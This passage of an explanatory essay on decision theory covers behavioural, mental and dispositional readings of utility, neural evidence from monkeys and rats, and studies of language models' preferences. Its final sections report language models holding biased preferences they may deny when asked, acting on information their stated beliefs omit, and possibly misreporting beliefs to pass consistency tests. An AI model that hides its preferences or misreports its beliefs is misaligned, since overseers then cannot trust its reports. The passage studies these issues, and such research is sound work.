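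Realists can still use the theorem for measurement. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes measuring degrees of belief and desire from justifying claims about what rational beliefs and desires are like. A realist who already has reason to think that someone maximises expected utility can use that person's choices to measure their desires, without claiming that the desires consist in the choices.

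### The case for reading the theory behaviourally

Gul and Pesendorfer defended the behavioural reading in *The case for mindless economics* (2008), when other economists were calling for more psychology in models of choice. They say an individual prefers x to y if and only if she would choose x over y, given the opportunity. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also attribute to them the claims that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. The two descriptions of the tea drinker would then be equivalent, whatever she said about how much she likes coffee.

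Dietrich and List reply that no science has a fixed stock of evidence. Microscopes let biologists see what they could previously only guess at, and economists may likewise learn from what people report or from measurements of their bodies. A theory can also be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots they dig up to develop theories about how people lived. So even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about more than choices.

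Beliefs cause a further problem for the view that preferences are choices. In an example from *Preferences* (Guala, 2019), Tony prefers the restaurant Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli and believes that both are open. Both men go to Bella Napoli, so they behave the same way despite having opposite preferences. We could ask what Tony would choose if he believed both restaurants were open, but then we would be using a belief to define a preference.

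Games raise a similar difficulty, which Moscati credits to the economists Ran Spiegler and Andrew Caplin, among others, in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021). Game theory relies on each player's preferences among outcomes that depend on what other players do. A goalkeeper may prefer that the striker shoot to the left, but she never gets to choose where the striker shoots.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a milder behavioural reading. She accepts that we must describe a person's options in a way that fits that person's beliefs, so Tony is choosing between a meal and a locked door. But she thinks we can still understand preferences as choices between options described this way.

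Thoma thinks the behavioural reading is appealing because it doesn't tie decision theory to any account of the psychology behind choice. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how these work. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If preferences are only patterns in choice, the theory applies to any agent that chooses consistently, whatever goes on inside it.

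Philosophers usually object that if utilities only summarize preferences, the theory can't explain anything. We ordinarily explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee and believed there was coffee in it. Her desire and belief caused her to drink, and they were also her reasons. If utilities and probabilities are mental states, they seem to provide the same sort of explanation more precisely.

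Thoma argues that the desires in everyday explanations don't match the preferences in decision theory, which are much more specific. The everyday explanation of why a woman pours herself coffee is simply that she wants to drink some. But suppose she pours herself coffee on Monday, when the pot is full, and goes without on Tuesday, when only one cup is left and her flatmate is still asleep. A preference for coffee over no coffee doesn't fit both choices. To find a consistent preference ranking, we have to distinguish drinking coffee when there is plenty from drinking the last cup, and perhaps also mornings when she is late from mornings when she isn't.

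She probably doesn't have a separate attitude to each of these detailed outcomes, and a preference for exactly what she chose hardly explains why she chose it. A better explanation is that she likes coffee and is considerate to her flatmate. We can infer these broader attitudes from the pattern of her choices, and Thoma thinks this is easier if we don't first assume that the pattern consists of mental states.

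A defender of the mental reading could reply that people have many attitudes they have never put into words. If we asked the woman whether she would take the last cup on a morning when she was early, she might answer at once, and we could count that readiness as a preference. But liking coffee and caring about her flatmate would probably still explain her answer.

Responding to a related paper by Thoma, Moscati agrees that ignoring the psychology has the benefits she describes, but objects that she doesn't weigh them against the drawbacks. These are greatest when people systematically violate the theory. An observer could predict what the woman who followed her mother's umbrella rule would do until she had to carry a manuscript, but after that the observer needed to know how she decided.

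### The case for reading it mentally

Hausman holds that preferences are total comparative evaluations. To prefer one option to another is to judge it better in light of everything one considers relevant, including moral commitments as well as desires. So someone who has promised to visit her uncle can prefer the visit to an evening out, even though she desires the visit less.

This captures what people often mean when they say what they would prefer, all things considered. But it sets a demanding standard for preferences, since few shoppers weigh all their commitments when comparing brands of soap. The philosopher Erik Angner objects that there is little evidence that economists treat preferences this way. Moscati agrees, and thinks that in practice economists come closer to treating them as simple desires.

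Dietrich and List don't need preferences to be judgements of this kind. They argue that we should treat the mental states in our best theories of choice as we treat electrons. Nobody sees electrons directly, but cloud chamber trails and the success of physics are good reasons to believe in them. If the best-confirmed and simplest explanation of people's choices includes preferences and beliefs, we have the same kind of reason to believe in those. They agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to replace decision theory with a theory of the brain, but they regard minds and brains as different levels of explanation.

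In the 2016 version of their paper, Dietrich and List draw on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On this view, anything that motivates an agent's actions in the right way is a preference. Guala finds this suspiciously easy, because it implies that economists have been talking about mental states all along, without having to change anything they do. Economists who disagree about psychology disagree about whether to investigate the processes that produce preferences, and functionalism doesn't settle that.

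Moscati objects that functionalism makes a theory's preferences real by fiat, and he doubts there is a single best theory of choice. Theories in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition include preferences, while the heuristics that Simon and Gigerenzer studied are simple rules that people can follow without them. If both kinds of theory are respectable, we can't use functionalism to determine which mental states people have.

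This is a serious problem for anyone already confident that preferences are real, but it doesn't refute the more cautious claim that they are real if the best theories turn out to include them. Physicists were in a similar position when they had rival theories of matter. Even if preferences are real, utilities might not be, because a successful theory could include comparisons between options without giving any role to how strongly one option is preferred to another.

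### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both readings. He thinks that preferring x to y means being disposed, given one's beliefs, to choose x over y in suitable circumstances. This disposition is distinct from behaviour, since Tony is disposed to choose Pizza Vesuvio even while he is walking to Bella Napoli. It also need not be a mental state, because different things can cause the same disposition in different agents.

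Guala shows this with intransitive preferences, which run in a circle. Suppose a committee of three has to choose between candidates A, B and C. One member ranks them A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. In majority votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

A single person can have the same preferences for a different reason. Suppose she chooses the job with the higher salary if the salaries differ by more than £2,000, and otherwise the job with the shorter commute.

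| | Salary | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | £30,000 | 10 minutes |
| Job B | £31,500 | 20 minutes |
| Job C | £33,000 | 30 minutes |

A person comparing three jobs might prefer A to B and B to C because of the commute, but C to A because of the salary. Her preferences are intransitive because she follows a rule of thumb, which psychology can explain. A committee's preferences can also be intransitive, but the explanation is its voting procedure rather than its psychology.

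On Guala's view, the theory of choice uses people's preferences to explain their behaviour, while psychology explains why they have those preferences. He compares preference with force in physics and fitness in biology, which are also abstract concepts that cover many different causes. This view fits how widely economists use the theory. But Guala concedes a good deal to the view that utilities are mental states, because he accepts that the causes of preferences in individual people are mainly psychological. It is also unclear what it means for a simple animal's dispositions to depend on its beliefs. For an animal like a jellyfish, "belief" would have to mean something much simpler, such as the information it registers.

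### Guiding, assessing and explaining choices

The best reading may depend on what we want the theory for. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) argues that the mental reading is preferable for describing how people choose, but that for normative purposes we need the behaviouristic reading, on which credences and utilities merely represent preferences.

The normative half of this is hard to reconcile with Meacham and Weisberg's view that defining utility by preference trivialises the norm of maximising it. Which side seems right depends on what the norm is supposed to be. If the norm is to have coherent preferences, we can state it without mentioning any mental quantity, and we can argue for it by pointing out, for example, that people with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. If the norm is to pursue what one wants most, given what one believes, then Jones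 should have drunk the whisky, and we can't state the norm without referring to his desires.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that the theory has three jobs and that no reading suits all of them. It is supposed to guide people's decisions, to let others assess those decisions, and to explain and predict what people do. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of his book of the same name, sets out his case against several readings:

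- *Utility measures preferences, and choices reveal preferences.* A person can use the theory to make her preferences consistent. But it doesn't restrict what she may choose in a new situation, and it can't explain her choices by their causes.
- *A person has a preference only when her choices and her words agree.* If they disagree, she has to decide which to endorse. But to decide that, she needs a considered preference about which to endorse, and so on without end.
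- *Utility measures how good outcomes are.* Others can now assess her choices even in new situations. But she has access to what is good only through her own beliefs, so the theory can't guide her, and facts she doesn't know about can't explain what she does.

Bermúdez finds similar conflicts elsewhere in the theory, for instance over what counts as a single outcome. In an example from the philosopher Frederic Schick, a surgeon operating on a murderer assigns different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives". We have to treat these as two outcomes to predict what she will do, but we may have to insist that they are the same event when we assess her decision.

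Decisions over time produce another conflict. Suppose a woman would like to go to a bar tonight and not drink, but knows that once she is there she will want to drink. A theory that guides her choice now has to start from her present preferences, and under that theory her best choice may be to stay at home. When we assess or explain her behaviour, we treat her as one person over the whole evening, and may expect her to go and not drink.

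Okasha suggests using a different reading of utility for each job. Bermúdez thinks this fails because the jobs depend on each other. He argues that the axioms have authority over a person's beliefs and preferences only because she uses those beliefs and preferences to decide what to do. So a reading that can't guide decisions can't be used to assess them either. He concludes that no reading can do even one of the jobs.

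Buchak is convinced by most of the case against a single reading, but not by this last step. She points out that Bermúdez's own examples involve assessing things the person can't deliberate about, such as whether she set up her decision problem correctly. We can say that a hiker should have noticed a second path, although no rule for choosing between the options she had in mind would have helped her see it. So a theory might be a good standard for assessing choices without being a complete guide to making them.

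Buchak suggests we could instead assess people only by what they do with the information available to them. On this view, the hiker chose rationally, and failing to notice the path was a different kind of mistake. This makes the standard weaker and more dependent on the individual, but Buchak isn't sure how bad that is. We could then use some of the readings that guide decisions to assess them as well.

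Parts of the case against the separate readings can be resisted too. Someone who says she prefers salad but always orders chips can think about which preference to endorse until she reaches a view. She doesn't have to calculate the answer, just as people can stop deliberating without first working out whether to stop. And a doctor who doesn't know which treatment is best can still be guided by how good each is likely to be, given her evidence. She can also believe that one treatment would probably be better and still give the other because it is less trouble, so her beliefs about what is good are not just a restatement of her choices. This counts against Bermúdez's view that a subjective notion of goodness has the same problems as reading utility off preferences.

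If utility is strength of desire, it can partly do all three jobs. Jones could have asked himself how much he wanted the whisky. We can say that he chose badly given what he wanted, and we can look for whatever interfered with his desire, such as a habit of abstaining. But we can't use his desires to show that he was wrong to want the whisky. And because people often don't choose by averaging, we couldn't reliably predict their choices even if we knew exactly how strong their desires were.

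## Evidence of utilities inside brains and language models

The designer of the automated taxi described earlier can identify the code that computes its utilities. If the designer lowers the motorway's rating from −28 to −35, below the −30 of the back roads, the taxi takes the back roads instead. Brains and language models contain many quantities that nobody has labelled, so researchers need experiments to find out whether any of them works like the taxi's ratings.

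A quantity of that kind should have three properties:

- *It tracks value across different goods.* A signal that rises with the amount of juice on offer but ignores food and money only measures juice.
- *It predicts new choices*, beyond those that researchers used to identify it.
- *Changing it changes what the system chooses.* The taxi may also show its passenger an expected arrival time, which varies with the utility of the route. But altering the display doesn't send the taxi down a different road.

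A utility function fitted to someone's choices can cover many goods and predict new choices, but it exists only on paper, so there is nothing inside the person to change. An internal quantity that covered many goods, predicted new choices and could be changed would be good evidence for realism about utility. We still wouldn't know whether the quantity was pleasure, strength of desire or a judgement of what is good.

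### Neurons that follow the value of a juice

The best-known candidate for a utility signal in the brain is in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between juices. No choice was correct or incorrect, so the researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from each monkey's choices. They then looked for neurons whose activity varied with that value.

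Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If a drop of apple juice counts as 1, a drop of grape juice counts as 3.

| Offer | Value of the grape juice | Value of the apple juice | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 3 | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 3 | 6 | Apple | 6 |
| 2 grape or 2 apple | 6 | 2 | Grape | 6 |

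Six drops of apple juice and two drops of grape juice differ in taste and volume, but both have a value of 6. A neuron that responds equally when the monkey chooses either seems to track value.

Experiments of this kind have found some neurons that track the value of one of the juices on offer, others that track which juice the monkey chooses, and others that track the value of the chosen juice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* suggests that these neurons are the building blocks of a decision circuit, because they represent both the inputs and the output of a choice. They represent the values of the juices themselves, rather than of the monkey's movements or the side on which a juice appears. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, also concluded that how neurons encode a juice's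 value doesn't depend on which other juice is on offer.

Brain scans suggest that people have something similar for a wider range of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether all values share a common currency, but it cites evidence that the same brain regions respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one experiment, activity in part of these regions varied with the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces.

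These findings fit the view that utility is strength of desire, since the neurons' activity tracks how much the monkey wants each offer, as far as we can tell from its choices. But the monkey chose between guaranteed amounts of juice, not lotteries, so its choices can't establish a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. The table is based on the assumption that two drops are worth twice as much as one.

### Dopamine and marginal utility

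Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) used lotteries in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*. They studied dopamine neurons, which respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

The researchers first measured the utility of juice for two monkeys, assigning 0.1 ml a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between an even gamble on those two amounts and 0.76 ml for certain, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. They then used 0.76 ml as a prize in new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and repeated this until they had a detailed utility curve.

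For both monkeys, the curve grew steeper over small amounts of juice and flattened out over large ones. The monkeys accordingly took risks when the prizes were small and avoided them when the prizes were large. The curves also predicted well how much the monkeys would value 12 gambles that the researchers had not used to draw the curves.

Next, the researchers recorded 83 dopamine neurons, 52 in one monkey and 31 in the other, in a task without choices. The monkey saw a picture showing which of three even gambles it was about to receive, and then got the juice. The last column shows the neurons' response to the larger prize, as an effect size relative to their baseline activity.

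| Gamble | Average prize | Larger prize minus average | Response to larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.6 |

The neurons responded about twice as strongly to the middle gamble as to the other two. They would have responded equally to all three if they measured surprise in millilitres. The utility curves were steepest at the middle gamble, so an extra 0.15 ml added the most utility there. Economists call this extra utility marginal utility.

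The utility curve drawn from a monkey's choices matches the activity of its neurons when it isn't choosing. This is some evidence for realism, because a constructivist has no particular reason to expect the match. The match also supports a cardinal scale, because the steepness of a curve is meaningful only if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

However, three gambles can't identify the scale exactly, since a slightly stretched version of the curve would also be steepest in the middle. The method also assumed that the monkeys gave an even chance a weight of one half, which people don't always do. When the monkeys got the smaller prize, the neurons' activity did not reliably follow marginal utility. Stauffer and colleagues suggest this may be because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that their activity has little room to fall.

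The experiment is also better evidence about learning than about choosing. The researchers found that the responses were enough to train a learning program to predict the expected utility of the gambles. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* proposes a mechanism by which animals maximize reward, with this signal as the key component. But a response to juice that has already arrived can't show that neurons compare utilities before a choice, and the recordings don't measure how much the monkeys enjoyed the juice.

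The two monkeys' utility scales had no common anchor points, so Stauffer and colleagues did not average the results. Electrodes in both brains did not give the researchers a basis for comparing one monkey's utility with the other's.

### Interfering with the orbitofrontal cortex

To show that a signal affects choices, researchers have to change it. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, experiments have shown that neurons that track the values of offers causally affect choices. The paper adds that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts the comparison of values without altering the values themselves.

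Without stimulation, the monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. If stimulation raised the value of grape juice, the monkey might demand four drops of apple juice for it. If stimulation only disrupted the comparison, the monkey would still be indifferent at three drops, but it would more often choose the grape juice over five drops of apple juice.

Experiments that shut down the orbitofrontal cortex have given less consistent results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the finding in its title, but only for the medial part of the area. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of such experiments as conflicting. It adds that other brain regions also represent subjective value, and that interfering with them influences decisions too. An animal might therefore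 still choose normally after losing one region because others compensate.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, emphasize that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose value they have directly experienced. They describe an alternative view, that the area represents the structure of a task or environment, which the animal uses to predict outcomes, including their value. On this view, damage to the area would impair some choices even if the area didn't contain a utility function.

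### Lowering the value of a reward

Researchers can also change what a reward is worth to an animal and see whether its behaviour changes. In a typical experiment, they train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they make the pellets less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses. They deliver no pellets during this test, so the rat can't learn from pressing that it no longer likes them.

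If the rat presses less, it has presumably combined what it knows about the lever with what it has learned about the pellets. If it presses as often as before, it is probably acting from habit.

Suppose each press brings a pellet with probability 0.5, and a pellet is worth 1 to the rat before it gets ill and −1 afterwards. A rat that calculates the value of pressing from the value of the pellet gets 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 after the illness and stops. A rat that learns like the simulated animal in the earlier grid experiment has instead stored a value of 0.5 for pressing, and that value doesn't change until the rat presses and gets a pellet it dislikes.

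Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes in a similar way. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, describes neurons there that respond to an odour the animal associates with a particular juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This suggests that the neurons reflect the juice's current value to the animal, not only a stored record of its past value.

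These experiments are evidence about whether an animal calculates, but they don't show that it has a cardinal utility function. A rat that followed the rule "don't work for food that made you ill" would also stop pressing.

### The case against a common currency in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that many neurons' activity varies with value, but they doubt that those neurons represent value as a single cardinal number that covers every kind of good. They think the brain may be able to compute such numbers but doesn't usually choose that way.

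Choices seldom require precise values. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car will take the orange, and someone who needs to get across town will take the car. Neither has to work out how much a car is worth in oranges. Precise values would help most when two options are nearly equal, but then the brain would lose little by picking at random or repeating an earlier choice.

Value is also hard to identify in the brain because it varies with many other things. An animal may pay more attention to an option it prefers and move towards it more vigorously, so a neuron that follows attention or vigour will also appear to follow value. Choices are an imperfect guide to value because they also reflect a tendency to press the same button again, or how long the animal has looked at each option. If we include all of these influences in an option's value, an apple could have one value after an orange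 and another after a banana. Hayden and Niv argue that a value that changes with every recent event explains nothing that the events don't already explain.

Different methods of measuring value give different answers, but they should agree if the brain had a single value function. Hayden and Niv cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who concluded from such inconsistencies that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

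Hayden and Niv propose that animals learn directly what to do, rather than learning values. For example, an animal might start by pressing two levers equally often. Whenever a press turns out better than usual, the animal becomes a little more likely to press that lever again. It could end up choosing the better lever almost every time without storing how much either lever is worth.

This is a serious alternative for animals that have made the same choice thousands of times, as Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys had. It seems less able to explain why a rat stops pressing a lever before any press has brought it a pellet it now dislikes, because its tendency to press should not have changed yet. The inconsistency between methods counts against a fixed store of values more than against values that the brain works out afresh for each choice. In their recordings, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that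 the value of a juice stayed the same across menus, whereas Hayden and Niv say that many supposed value signals change with the options on offer.

The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has argued that a neural notion of utility makes the concept less precise. Suppose the tea drinker's utility for coffee were 0.5 when measured by a brain scan and 0.6 when inferred from her choices between lotteries. An economist who wanted to predict her choices and a neuroscientist would each have no reason to adopt the other's number. The scan would tell us something about her brain, but we would then have two quantities called utility.

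### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model, which is easier than recording a brain, but they still have to work out what the recorded numbers represent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) first studied the choices of 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They drew pairs from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, then asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers generally asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders.

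They then assigned each outcome x a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if a horse has a mean utility of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

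A single utility function fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models'. The largest models' preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers.

The gaps between these utilities are estimated from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another. Lotteries aren't used to estimate them, so they provide a useful independent check. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility to each lottery in the same way as to any other outcome, then compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The difference was smaller in larger models.

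The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning. So the larger models' preferences fit expected utility theory more closely. A constructivist can accept these findings because they are about preferences.

Because the models could only answer "A" or "B", their answers can't show whether a model is unable to compare two outcomes, which would be a departure from the theory. When models had no clear preference, some always chose "A" or always chose "B", whichever outcome that letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, which made the estimated utilities better at predicting other choices. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes might behave in the same way.

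Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models using linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's internal activations, with the weights chosen in this case to predict the model's preferences. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

The probes show that information about the preferences is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose. The researchers also trained one model on choices to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because they trained it on choices, the experiment doesn't show that the quantity found by the probes controls the model's choices.

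Some of the fitted preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly. On a behavioural reading, the model's choices determine what it prefers, but someone who thinks preferences are judgements also has to weigh the denial. The utilities don't measure how good the outcomes are on either view.

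### Whether preferred outcomes act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work for what they strongly want, as we expect people to. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes in four areas; the models included GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Three areas concerned lives saved, which varied by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The 28 fits, one for each model in each area, correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9%.

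They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that each task was a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the outcomes, judged which entry was better.

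If the utilities acted as incentives, the high-utility versions should have won clearly more than half of the 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties. They won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also made three other comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the judges could tell:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% confidence interval |
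|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to perform well, not urged | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

An agent that maximizes expected utility wouldn't always work harder for a better prize. Suppose extra effort raises its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers its utility by 1. For a prize worth 10, the effort changes its expected utility by 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, so it should make the effort. For a prize worth 2, the change is 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4, so it shouldn't. But if effort doesn't lower its utility, it should make the effort for either prize. And if it believes the prizes' sponsor doesn't exist, neither prize gives it a reason to try.

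The models wrote better when the researchers urged them to perform well, so they don't seem to have been doing their best for every prize. They also wrote no better for high-utility outcomes than for a fixed, generally good outcome offered without this encouragement. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives, they wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

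The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and this is harder to rule out. They wrote worse when the money would go to a harmful cause, so they didn't ignore what was at stake. But their training may have taught them to respond badly to any mention of harm, whether or not they believe it is real.

The study is therefore evidence against reading these utilities as strengths of desire, at least if desires are supposed to motivate more than answers to questions. The utilities can still be used to summarize a model's choices, which they predicted very well. The preferences may also affect other behavior. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also report that Slama and colleagues found models' preferences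 were linked to their advice about donations and to what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they accept that goal-like behaviour could appear in settings they didn't try.

### Whether a model's stated beliefs explain its actions

Choices depend on beliefs as well as utilities, and we couldn't tell from the tea drinker's choices whether she was 50% or 60% confident that her friend would bring tea. We could ask her, but this helps only if her answer matches the belief she acts on.

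Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a way to test this in language models without assuming what the models' utilities are. They gave a model information about a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second, they asked whether the model would diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

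If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's condition, its diagnosis should reveal nothing more about that condition. Suppose the model gives each of 30 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses ten of them with it. If five of those ten have the disease, but only four of the other 20 do, the model must have used information that the stated 30% left out.

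As the stated probability rises, the model should also shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues checked whether any set of utilities would make the shifts consistent, without assuming which actions were more worthwhile. They let the utilities depend only on the action and on whether the patient was ill. Utilities that could also depend on the details of each patient would fit any behaviour.

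The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, for 16 combinations. In all 16, the model's actions revealed information that its stated probability did not, though usually only a little. Using the action as well as the probability to predict patients' conditions, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of about 5 or 6% for GPT-5 at both reasoning levels and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

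Actions shifted with the stated probabilities more reliably. They clearly moved in a consistent direction in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly failed to in one, Llama 4 Scout's diagnoses of children with fever. The other six results were inconclusive.

So a stated probability seems to be a fairly good but incomplete guide to what these models act on. In terms of expected utility theory, this is evidence about the models' beliefs, and it provides almost no evidence about their utilities. Passing both tests would show only that a model behaved, on the cases tested, like some nearly rational agent with the beliefs it reported. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.
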